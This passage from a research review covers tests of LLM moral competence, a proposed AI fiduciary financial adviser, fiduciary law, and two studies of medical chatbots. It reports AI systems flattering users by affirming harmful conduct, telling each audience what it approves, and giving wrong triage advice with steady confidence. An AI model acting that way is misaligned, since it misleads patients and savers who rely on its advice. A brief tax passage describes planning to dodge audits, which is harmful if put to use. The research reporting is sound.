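A moral choice usually involves several considerations, and one may matter only because of another. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects his surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. To test whether a model can tell which facts matter, the roadmap proposes questions with morally relevant and irrelevant parts that testers can swap. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant part changes, but not when an irrelevant part does.

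This would be easy to apply to the 84-year-old woman deciding about a blood thinner. A tester could first have her say that she fears a stroke above all, and then that she fears a long hospital stay more. The recommendation should change. The tester could then move her appointment from Monday to Tuesday, which should not change the recommendation. Both checks are necessary because a chatbot that always replied "ask your doctor" would pass the second but fail the first.

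Testers must agree beforehand on which facts are relevant, which can be difficult. They will agree that the day of the week is irrelevant, but they may disagree about whether it matters that the patient's daughter is exhausted from looking after her. Some people think a patient may reasonably take this into account, while others worry that it puts pressure on her.

### Disagreement between cultures

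Moral views also differ between cultures. In some places, relatives expect to hear about a terminal cancer before the patient does and may ask the doctor not to tell her, while in others doctors would regard keeping it from her as a betrayal. Testers from two such places could disagree about whether the same answer was competent. The roadmap offers no test that solves this problem, but Haas and colleagues suggest that a global initiative may have to develop separate evaluations for different cultures.

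LLMs can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A model might therefore pass the test in both places by telling each tester what people there approve of. This could be tact, or the same tendency to please that the tests for imitation are meant to expose.

Separate tests for each culture also require someone to decide what that culture thinks, even though a patient may disagree with her own family. A chatbot giving advice can avoid part of this problem by asking the patient how much she wants to know and whom she wants told. But asking her already puts her wishes ahead of her family's, and people disagree about whether that is right.

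### Finding what matters in a cluttered story

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with people on five parts of moral competence. After reading a story, each respondent had to pick out the morally relevant features, say how important each was, explain why it mattered, reach an overall judgement, and name any further information that would help. The models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, and DeepSeek V3. OpenAI paid for part of the research.

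The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier research. In one, a nurse has to decide about a digital record system that saves time, but some elderly patients miss the personal touch. Twenty-two members of the public also answered questions about the stories, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

The researchers used these comparisons to estimate a number, β, for each model. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so a β of zero means an even chance. Four of the six models beat the humans at picking out the relevant features. GPT-4o had the highest β, 0.33, which gives its answer a 58% chance of being preferred. That lead is modest, but the models' answers were compared with selected human answers, not average ones. No model did significantly worse than the humans on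 any of the five tasks.

However, these stories already pointed out much of what was morally relevant. The one about the nurse includes the benefit, the people who would lose out, and the question of whether she should ignore their concerns. Real patients rarely describe their problems so neatly. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories from unpublished material, removed words that would signal a moral issue, and included irrelevant details. They also collected answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

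This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. Claude came last with a β of −0.35, which means a judge would prefer its answer to the human one only 41% of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the humans. Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how important each feature was. But no model differed significantly from the humans in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the humans at noticing missing information.

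Noticing what matters may be the most important of these skills for giving advice. The woman who feels she has been a burden to her daughter might mention it halfway through a message about pharmacy opening hours and her grandson's visit. A chatbot that misses the remark will not ask about it, even if it could discuss the subject well when prompted.

The experiment doesn't prove that the clutter caused the drop, because other things changed too. The models could have seen the old stories in training but not the new ones, and most of the judges now lived in Britain instead of North America. In both experiments the judges may have reacted to style, since LLMs and people write differently. They rated the philosophers no higher than the public on any task. Philosophers may be no better at these tasks, or the judges may have failed to recognise their better answers.

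Very few researchers had tested this skill directly. Snoswell and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the experiments, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated LLMs on ethics. By their count, only one paper required models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. All but one scored the models' verdicts, but fewer than half had the models justify them. Only three tested whether a model could recognize when it needed more information, although doctors and financial advisers spend much of their time asking questions.

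Snoswell and colleagues also object to how researchers score the answers. Fifty-two of the papers compared a model's verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of a group of volunteers. Where reasonable people disagree, there may be no single correct answer. A model can also match the majority without reasoning morally. Kilov and colleagues compare such a model to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions, which would get the easy ones right but also reproduce all the common mistakes.

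They would rather mark the quality of the reasoning and ask whether a verdict is reasonable, which only ten of the papers did. This suits questions like how much a stroke matters compared with a bleed. It works less well for questions in medicine and finance that have a correct answer, because thoughtful reasons for bad advice don't help the patient who follows it. Marking reasonableness also gives the marker's own moral views more influence.

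### Do newer models do better?

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Two 2026 papers offer some support for this. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who also worked on the 2025 experiments and the survey, co-authored both, so the more hopeful results come partly from the same people as the earlier doubts.

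*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. It then listed them again with distractions added within the case (irrelevant details) or before it (an emotional story or an unrelated chat). A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

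The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61, so the models were identifying much of the same moral content despite the distractions. A much smaller and older model scored close to 0.61 under several conditions, which shows that the method can detect at least some failures.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't repeat the comparison with humans, because no people answered the questions or judged the answers. The program also finds the closest match for each feature and averages the results, which can hide the loss of the one feature that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features of a patient's case, including her remark about being a burden. In the cluttered version, the model omits that remark, and the closest match scores 0.55. If the other nine features each have a match that scores 0.88, the average is still 0.85, about the same as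 the best models' scores in the study. Kilov and colleagues admit that their measure may be too coarse to register some moral changes, since the distractions often changed how many features a model listed. They also say that reasoning well about written cases doesn't establish moral competence in practice.

The other paper, Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), attributes low scores on another test, MoReBench, partly to the marking. MoReBench, which other researchers released in 2025, has 1,000 moral dilemmas with marking schemes written by philosophers. Strong models had scored only about 60% to 75% on it. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking schemes themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the schemes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' schemes.

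Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were so specific that a good answer could fail to meet them. After they had 44% of the criteria rewritten in more general terms, the average score rose from 71% to 89%. But broader criteria are easier to meet, and two of the models being scored helped rewrite them. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them.

The result is less impressive because small models did almost as well at writing the schemes. Mistral 7B's schemes covered 86% of the philosophers' content. Yet in Oh and Demberg's experiment, a version of Mistral 7B usually changed its choice when the two outcomes switched places. A model can apparently list what matters in a dilemma and still choose according to a label.

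Something similar may happen in stronger models. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted LLMs' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from that study and found that the models still listed much the same features. Both findings could be right. After hearing a saver's sad story, a financial chatbot might name the same risks as before but give them less weight. A test that checked only its list of risks would miss the change in its advice.

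### When a chatbot only seems to care

People often rate AI's moral advice highly. UAB Reporter quotes May as saying that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even when the human writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024) reports that people rated an LLM's moral evaluations higher in quality than human ones, although the LLM did not pass the test of whether people could tell who had written what. May accepts that such advice can sound good, but says that calling it moral expertise assumes an ability nobody yet knows how to test for. Ratings like these measure moral performance at best, and they may partly measure how pleasant the advice is to read.

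Language models can sound pleasant by taking the user's side, which is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. For example, if people took the user's side in 40 out of 100 cases, the models would take it in about 60.

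They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed real conflicts in their own lives. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that their willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict fell by up to 28%, and that the effect persisted when the model used a neutral tone and when participants knew the reply came from AI.

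Cheng and colleagues report that participants also became more eager to keep using the model. This supports the suspicion that chatbots stay popular partly because they agree with people, and it gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem. The experiments were about personal quarrels rather than medical or financial advice. But a patient who hopes to hear that she can stop taking her tablets is also looking for agreement, and getting it could do her much more harm.

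Training a model to sound caring can also make it less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to answer more warmly, and reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that the warmer versions made more errors, including on medical knowledge. People reasonably treat a doctor's warmth as some evidence of goodwill, because it is hard to fake for years. A chatbot's warmth may show only that its developer trained it to sound that way.

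None of these studies measured whether a model with more moral competence gives safer medical or financial advice. To find out, researchers would need two versions of a model with equal medical knowledge, one of which did better when testers swapped the relevant and irrelevant facts of a case. They could give both versions the same patients' questions and have doctors count the harmful recommendations. If the more competent version made fewer of them, a hospital would have good reason to pay extra for it; otherwise, it would do better to spend the money on checking the answers.

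## Andrew Lo's proposal for an AI financial adviser with a fiduciary duty

Andrew Lo, an economist who directs the Laboratory for Financial Engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), planned to build something like moral competence into an AI financial adviser. He and Jillian Ross, a graduate student at MIT, set out the plan in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice* (2024). Lo has since changed his view of what LLMs lack, but his plan for the adviser has changed much less.

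### Why Lo and Ross called LLMs "inherently sociopathic"

Many people hire a financial adviser because money makes them anxious, and part of the adviser's job is to talk them out of bad decisions when the market falls. Lo and Ross doubted that an LLM could form the relationship this requires. They called it "inherently sociopathic", meaning that it cannot process the world with empathy, not that it wishes anyone harm. A human adviser who comforts a client has some idea of what the client is feeling and why. As far as they could tell, an LLM has no such model of other people's minds and produces comforting words from statistical patterns in its training text.

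They thought this explained why LLMs sound glib. An LLM can argue just as fluently for selling a share as for buying it, because neither side matters to it. Lawyers can do this too, and it's often useful, but it's dangerous for a client who treats conviction as a sign of good advice. A human adviser who thinks a plan is reckless will often hesitate or frown, while an LLM may recommend it in the same pleasant tone as a sensible one.

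Lo and Ross conceded that much financial advice doesn't need empathy. Advisers consider mathematical models essential for choosing investments, and these models reduce a client's feelings to a single number for risk. In the example of the saver with a mortgage, *k* was the equivalent number. Once he had decided how much worse a shortfall was than an equal gain, the rest was arithmetic. Empathy is more useful for helping him choose *k* honestly, and for keeping him calm when the fund loses money.

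### The proposed remedy

As a starting point, Lo and Ross wanted to give an LLM a "financial ethics module" drawn from industry codes of conduct, securities regulations, court cases, and seven acts of Congress passed between 1933 and 2010. They compared this material to a fossil record of the ways people have cheated investors. Securities lawyers learn from past frauds, and Lo and Ross expected an LLM to do so faster and more thoroughly.

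Vereckey reports in *Can generative AI provide trusted financial advice?* that Lo's group soon built a small version. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents, in this case financial lawsuits, and passes them to the LLM with the question. Lo reported that ChatGPT 4.0 was then "relatively fair" but that other LLMs still showed biases. Lawsuits are an incomplete guide to bad advice, because they cover only what somebody noticed and thought worth suing over. Investors may never sue over a fund that overcharges them slightly for thirty years, for example.

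Lo and Ross next propose selection by feedback. Trainee advisers improve through the reactions of mentors and clients, or else leave the profession. To give LLMs something similar, Lo and Ross draw on an evolutionary model that Lo published with Thomas Brennan in 2012. In that model, each individual chooses between two actions, the choice affects how many offspring it has, and the most successful behaviours spread over generations. Developers could treat versions of an LLM as the individuals and keep those whose advice did best.

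The difficulty is defining "best". Suppose developers start with 1,000 versions that have no skill, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year. After five years, about 31 of them (1,000 ÷ 2⁵) will have beaten it every year, and the developers would keep them even though they had only been lucky. Client ratings would be available sooner but might favour versions that flatter people. Experienced advisers could grade the advice instead, and the LLM would then learn their values as well as their skill.

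Lo and Ross did not expect LLMs to develop empathy just by getting bigger, so they suggested building in specialised structures to perform its function, much as particular areas of the brain have particular functions. They thought a model with such structures might also develop a sense of morality. This was a research agenda rather than a design, and success would not guarantee goodwill. A system that recognised a client's fear could use that knowledge to calm him down or to sell him something, and Lo and Ross warned that LLMs might become too persuasive.

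Finally, they wanted LLMs to have a kind of humility. An LLM should detect when it lacks information it needs, and defer to a human when a question is ethically ambiguous, as the volunteer on the debt helpline does when she passes a call to her supervisor. Deferring requires much less moral understanding than answering the question, but the LLM still has to detect that there is a question. Some of the LLMs that Kilov and colleagues tested in 2025 were worse than members of the public at picking out what mattered in a cluttered story. An LLM with that weakness would sometimes fail to defer when it should.

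Lo and Ross also saw that the module could help people evade the rules. Few would object to someone using an LLM to pay as little tax as the law allows. But he could instead drop the requirement to obey the law and ask for a plan with less than a 1% chance of an audit, less than a 1% chance that the auditor would detect anything improper, and a penalty below $1,000. His chance of getting caught would then be below 1 in 10,000, and his expected penalty below 10 cents. An LLM that learns from court cases what regulators punish may also learn what they tend to miss. Lo and Ross hoped that other LLMs would help to audit tax returns and detect fraud, but they expected an arms race.

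### How Lo's view changed

By July 2025 Lo believed that AI could meet the fiduciary standard within five years, according to InvestmentNews' *MIT's Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money* (2025). He became more optimistic after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December. Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* describes how Lo asked ChatGPT in 2022, and later GPT-5.2, what to do after losing over a quarter of one's life savings on shares. The 2022 version gave reasonable advice in a neutral tone, but one suggestion would have been wrong for most investors. GPT-5.2 began by saying it was sorry and that such a loss "can feel gut wrenching". Lo said the results "blew me away". He also thought GPT-5.2 was close to being able to tailor its advice to different people, if it couldn't already.

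A kind opening is evidence of moral performance, but the 2024 claim was about what lay behind the words, and a good enough simulation of empathy would have produced the same opening. A kind reply can also mislead. Lo took this one to mean that things would be all right, "both emotionally and financially". But a woman whose savings have fallen from $400,000 to $300,000 needs a 33% gain to recover, which she may never get if she is 80 and living on the money.

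Lo now thinks the main gap is legal. In PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI's Ability to Offer Financial Advice*, he says AI clearly has the financial expertise but lacks a fiduciary duty and cannot suffer consequences as a human adviser can. In the MIT talk that Vereckey reports, he said LLMs "will not go to prison" if they give bad advice or trade ahead of their clients.

In 2024 he objected that LLMs lack empathy, which their developers might be able to fix. This objection is about who is legally responsible for the advice, which doesn't depend on what the LLM understands. Even an LLM with perfect moral understanding would have no legal duty to the client, but Congress could impose one on the company behind a mediocre LLM without anyone retraining it.

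In *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026), Lo still plans to train a model on American financial law and court cases and to add modules for empathy, humility and fairness. He also still complains that LLMs sound authoritative when they are wrong. He expects AI to support or handle about 80% of advisory work, such as routine questions and standard planning, and humans to keep the other 20%, including decisions that involve a client's family or health.

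### What the duty requires of an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes American investment advisers fiduciaries but doesn't define the duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, explained in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) that the duty has two parts, care and loyalty.

Suppose the saver with the mortgage were American and had hired such an adviser. The duty of care requires her to make reasonable inquiries into his finances, experience and goals, which is how she would learn about the mortgage and how badly he would take a loss. She must investigate the share fund well enough to avoid relying on seriously inaccurate information, and reasonably believe that her advice is in his best interest. She must consider price, but needn't recommend the cheapest fund. If he pays her a continuing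 fee, she must also monitor his investments, and may need to ask about his goals again when he retires or divorces.

Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must not put her own interests ahead of her client's. If her fee is a percentage of whatever he invests, she must either remove that conflict or explain it fully enough for him to give informed consent. Even if he consents, her advice must be in his best interest. The client also can't waive the duty. The SEC considers a contract that says the adviser will not act as a fiduciary to be inconsistent with the Investment Advisers Act.

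The adviser can breach her duty without meaning to cheat her client. The duty of loyalty covers conflicts that might influence her "consciously or unconsciously", and negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's antifraud provisions. A regulator can therefore examine what she asked, checked and disclosed. The same approach could work for software, whose intentions, if it had any, would be hard to establish.

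### Human advisers who owe less

Many people who recommend investments are not fiduciaries. American stockbrokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers come under Regulation Best Interest. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (2025), this rule, like fiduciary duty, requires them to act in the customer's best interest and not put their own interests first. But it applies only when they make a recommendation, whereas an investment adviser's duty covers the whole relationship. The Department of Labor tried to extend fiduciary duty to people who advise workers on moving retirement savings out of an employer's plan. IBTimes UK reports that its rule collapsed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court.

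Human advice can also be expensive and badly tailored. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a study of Canadian households in which advisers' own investment preferences explained more of the differences between portfolios than clients' age or risk tolerance did. The advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust automatically as the investor ages. If investments returned 6% a year before costs, $100,000 would grow over 20 years to about $199,000 in the advised portfolio and $265,000 in the cheaper fund.

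If a saver's only alternative is a salesman on commission, a chatbot that earns nothing from his choice might well serve him better, even without a fiduciary duty. That is a good reason to compare a chatbot with the adviser a person would really have had, but somebody still needs to be responsible for the advice. A stockbroker has legal obligations even if he isn't a fiduciary, and his customer knows whom to complain about. Automated services can have conflicts of interest too. Feng and colleagues note that automated investment services often favour funds issued by the company that runs them.

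### Can rules stand in for understanding?

Much of the adviser's duty could become a checklist for software. A tester can check whether a chatbot asked about debts before recommending a fund, or disclosed a commission, without knowing what the chatbot understands. Sometimes the law also specifies what a client's interests are. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives the example of the prudent investor rule, under which trustees follow standard theory about balancing risk and return. The rule is comparatively easy to automate because it leaves out much of what people care about. For example, it wouldn't necessarily require a trustee to sell shares in a company whose politics the beneficiary detests.

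Rules are harder to write when the client's interests are less clear. People don't always act in their own interest, so a program can't infer it from their behaviour alone. Benthall and Shekman suggest that an AI adviser might learn what a client wants and then advise her as if she were more patient. Economists represent patience by a discount factor, β, the value someone places on a dollar next year compared with a dollar today. Suppose a client can spend $500 now or have $1,000 in ten years. If her β is 0.90, the later sum is worth 1,000 × 0.90¹⁰, or about $349, to her now, so she spends the $500. If the program uses 0.97 instead, the later sum is worth about $737, and it advises her to save.

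This would help a client who regrets every impulse purchase. But another client with the same β may be ill and not expect to live another ten years, and for her the advice would be terrible. A developer could add rules about illness, a dying husband or a daughter's last year at home, but the list would never be complete, whereas someone who understands why patience is usually good for people can see when it isn't.

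When the SEC faced this problem with human advisers, some people asked for detailed rules, but it kept to broad principles that advisers could apply to their own services. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* proposes instructing AI the same way, with legal standards that convey the spirit of an instruction when nobody can foresee every situation. This may well work better than a long list of rules, but "act in the client's best interest" helps only if the LLM can work out what that means for the client it is advising. Such standards therefore rely on something like moral understanding, which detailed rules can replace only in cases that someone anticipated.

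### Is a duty without a penalty empty?

According to Woods, Lo says that without accountability, the principle of acting in a client's best interest "has no teeth". That overstates the case for human advisers, many of whom would put their clients first even if no court could make them. A penalty can make an AI's advice safer only if it falls on people who can change the system and want to avoid the penalty.

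Even without a penalty, engineers can use a duty to decide what to build, and auditors can use it to decide what to look for. Benthall and Shekman turn fiduciary duty into six steps. The designers of a pension chatbot would first define its context, such as retirement advice for a single employer's staff, and then identify whose interests it serves. They would assess what those interests are and decide how to combine them when they conflict. They would then check that the chatbot was loyal, meaning that its objectives matched those interests, and that they had built it with as much care as the context requires. An auditor could check an existing chatbot against the same steps and publish the results.

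A voluntary duty is weak because keeping it can cost a company money. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that chatbots should consider users' best interests, disclose conflicts and protect private information. He admits that a chatbot that contradicts its users or refuses some of their requests may lose engagement in the short run. A company that accepted this loss would be competing with others that didn't. Lo is right that enforcement matters here, but the existence of a penalty isn't enough, since the taxpayer who expects to lose less than 10 cents also faces one.

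### Could a firm carry the duty for its model?

The SEC says that registered robo-advisers, which choose and manage investments with little or no human involvement, already owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser. Nobody had to show that the software understood loyalty before the law applied to these firms. Benthall and Shekman define fiduciary AI as AI that upholds the duties its operator owes. Erickson likewise places the duty on the companies that design and deploy chatbots, in answer to the objection that a mere tool can't be a fiduciary.

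ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) says that for centuries fiduciary duty was inseparable from human consciousness and conscience. But many registered advisers are companies, which have neither, and their clients can hold the company responsible as well as its staff. A company does have people who can decide how to build a system, notice that it is harming clients and withdraw it.

Benthall and Shekman imagine a case against Zmeta, a social media company with a fiduciary duty to its users, whose service turns out to be addictive. Zmeta's lawyers argue that it acted in good faith, because people who spend time on a service must be interested in it. A court might still find the company negligent for using engagement to measure users' interests when research had linked engagement to harm. It would not need to decide whether the software understood anything. The same reasoning would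 apply to a financial chatbot that learned to recommend whatever kept clients talking to it.

A fiduciary duty is harder to extend to a chatbot that answers questions about everything. A fiduciary's obligations depend on the role he has taken on, so Benthall and Shekman make context their first step. A robo-adviser has registered for a particular job and collects information about each client first. A general-purpose chatbot may get a question about a pension from someone it knows nothing about, halfway through a conversation about holidays. Erickson would impose the duty anyway on companies whose chatbots present themselves as advisers. He argues that this is feasible because law firms and medical offices manage it, but they can turn away clients whose problems they aren't qualified to handle.

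It can also be unclear which company is responsible. Suppose a brokerage builds an adviser on another company's LLM and instructs it to favour funds that pay commission. The brokerage wrote the instruction, so it is the obvious one to hold responsible. But if an update to the LLM made the adviser play down risk, the brokerage might not know, and the developer might never have agreed to advise anyone. Benthall told PYMNTS, IBTimes UK's source, that the question of who is responsible is "really unresolved".

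Lo told the Wall Street Journal that he wants to create an AI adviser that is "a true fiduciary", according to MIT News, and he plans to release it free to the public. A well-designed free model could give better advice than many people get now. But a client who loses her savings by following its advice will bear the loss herself unless some firm or institution has accepted the fiduciary duty, even if the model was designed to be loyal.

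## Two outside tests of medical chatbots: the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health triage study

Before a firm accepts responsibility for a chatbot's advice, it needs to know how often the advice is wrong. In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two outside attempts to measure this for medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) gave chatbots to ordinary people and checked the decisions those people made. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*) typed written cases into ChatGPT Health themselves and checked its answers.

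### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios for Bean's team at the University of Oxford, revising each until they agreed on the best course of action. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The possible answers, from least to most urgent, were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

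The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

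Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users had named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient than the name of the illness. About 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

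So the chatbots did not detectably improve or worsen people's decisions about where to go for help. But people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical questions.

### Where the information was lost

Much of the models' knowledge never reached the participants' answers, partly because the chatbots did not always name a relevant condition. They did so in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

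Patients often leave things out when they talk to doctors too, because they don't know which symptoms matter, but a doctor makes up for this by asking questions. Two participants given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, since the scenario described bleeding around the brain. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. GPT-4o could have avoided this mistake by asking how the headache began.

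The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in Britain. In two others, the chatbot first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details.

Even when the chatbot had named a relevant condition, the user's final answer often did not include one. Comparing the percentages shows that this happened in at least three conversations out of ten. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had picked at random.

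This is understandable. A doctor can rule out some of the illnesses on a list, but a person with no medical training may have only the chatbot's manner to judge by. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions, on conditions relevant to their ten scenarios, from MedQA, a standard collection. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But in several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

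Whoever writes a medical exam question has already done much of a doctor's work by choosing the facts that matter, describing them in medical language and listing the possible answers. A high score shows that a model can use those facts to reach the right answer, but not that it can get the facts from a worried person or explain the answer well enough that they act on it.

Some researchers try to get closer to real conversations by having a second LLM play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, using GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

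The simulations also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 10 percentage points higher at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, human users scored only about 3 points higher on average. Simulated and human scores for naming conditions were unrelated. An LLM playing a patient probably describes its symptoms more fully and in better order than a person in pain would, and it may also be better at using another LLM's replies.

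### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit.

Newer models have done well on some written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its answers to respiratory questions, and in 4 of 50 high-risk cases. Grok 4.1 did so in 11 of the 50. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency patients to hospital. The rule-based NHS 111 online symptom checker told one of them, who had a dangerous rise in eye pressure, to speak to a nurse by phone first.

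These results make it less likely that a chatbot will give bad advice when it has the facts. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could add little on that task. Larger gains would have to come from chatbots asking better questions and giving clearer answers, which can only be tested with real users.

### The ChatGPT Health study

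Ramaswamy and colleagues, at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one giving only symptoms and history and the other adding test results or examination findings. They then made 960 prompts by writing 16 variations of each of the 60 vignettes, changing the patient's race and sex, whether another person gave an opinion about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance.

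ChatGPT Health had to answer each vignette with one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had already set the correct answers. They chose a single letter for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring letters for the other half.

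In cases with a single correct letter, ChatGPT Health gave it 35.2% of the time for patients who could stay at home, 93.0% for those who should see a doctor within weeks, 76.9% for those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours, and 48.4% for emergencies. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) wrongly presents the 35% and 48% as error rates, which were in fact 64.8% and 51.6%. The medical magazine Pulse correctly gives 35% as the share of non-urgent cases that ChatGPT Health identified. In nearly all its errors on the non-urgent cases, ChatGPT Health sent people to a doctor unnecessarily, and in none did it send them to an emergency department.

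The 51.6% is the source of the widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patients needed. It represents 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%).

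In answers about the asthma attack, ChatGPT Health described the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then treated it as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Some ketoacidosis answers named the condition correctly but called it early or mild and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

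During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, which were a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original 64 would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its actual users, because that depends on which emergencies they have. The study does show that ChatGPT Health could repeatedly miss a serious asthma attack, even when the patient gave clear information.

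The number of prompts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the study's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so the 960 prompts did not amount to 960 separate tests. Asking about the same asthma attack 32 times shows how consistently ChatGPT Health gets that case wrong, but little about how it handles other emergencies.

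ChatGPT Health also reported almost as much confidence in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. The averages were 76.1% and 79.3%, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. A patient could not have used the stated confidence to decide when to get a second opinion.

### A friend's reassurance and a missing banner

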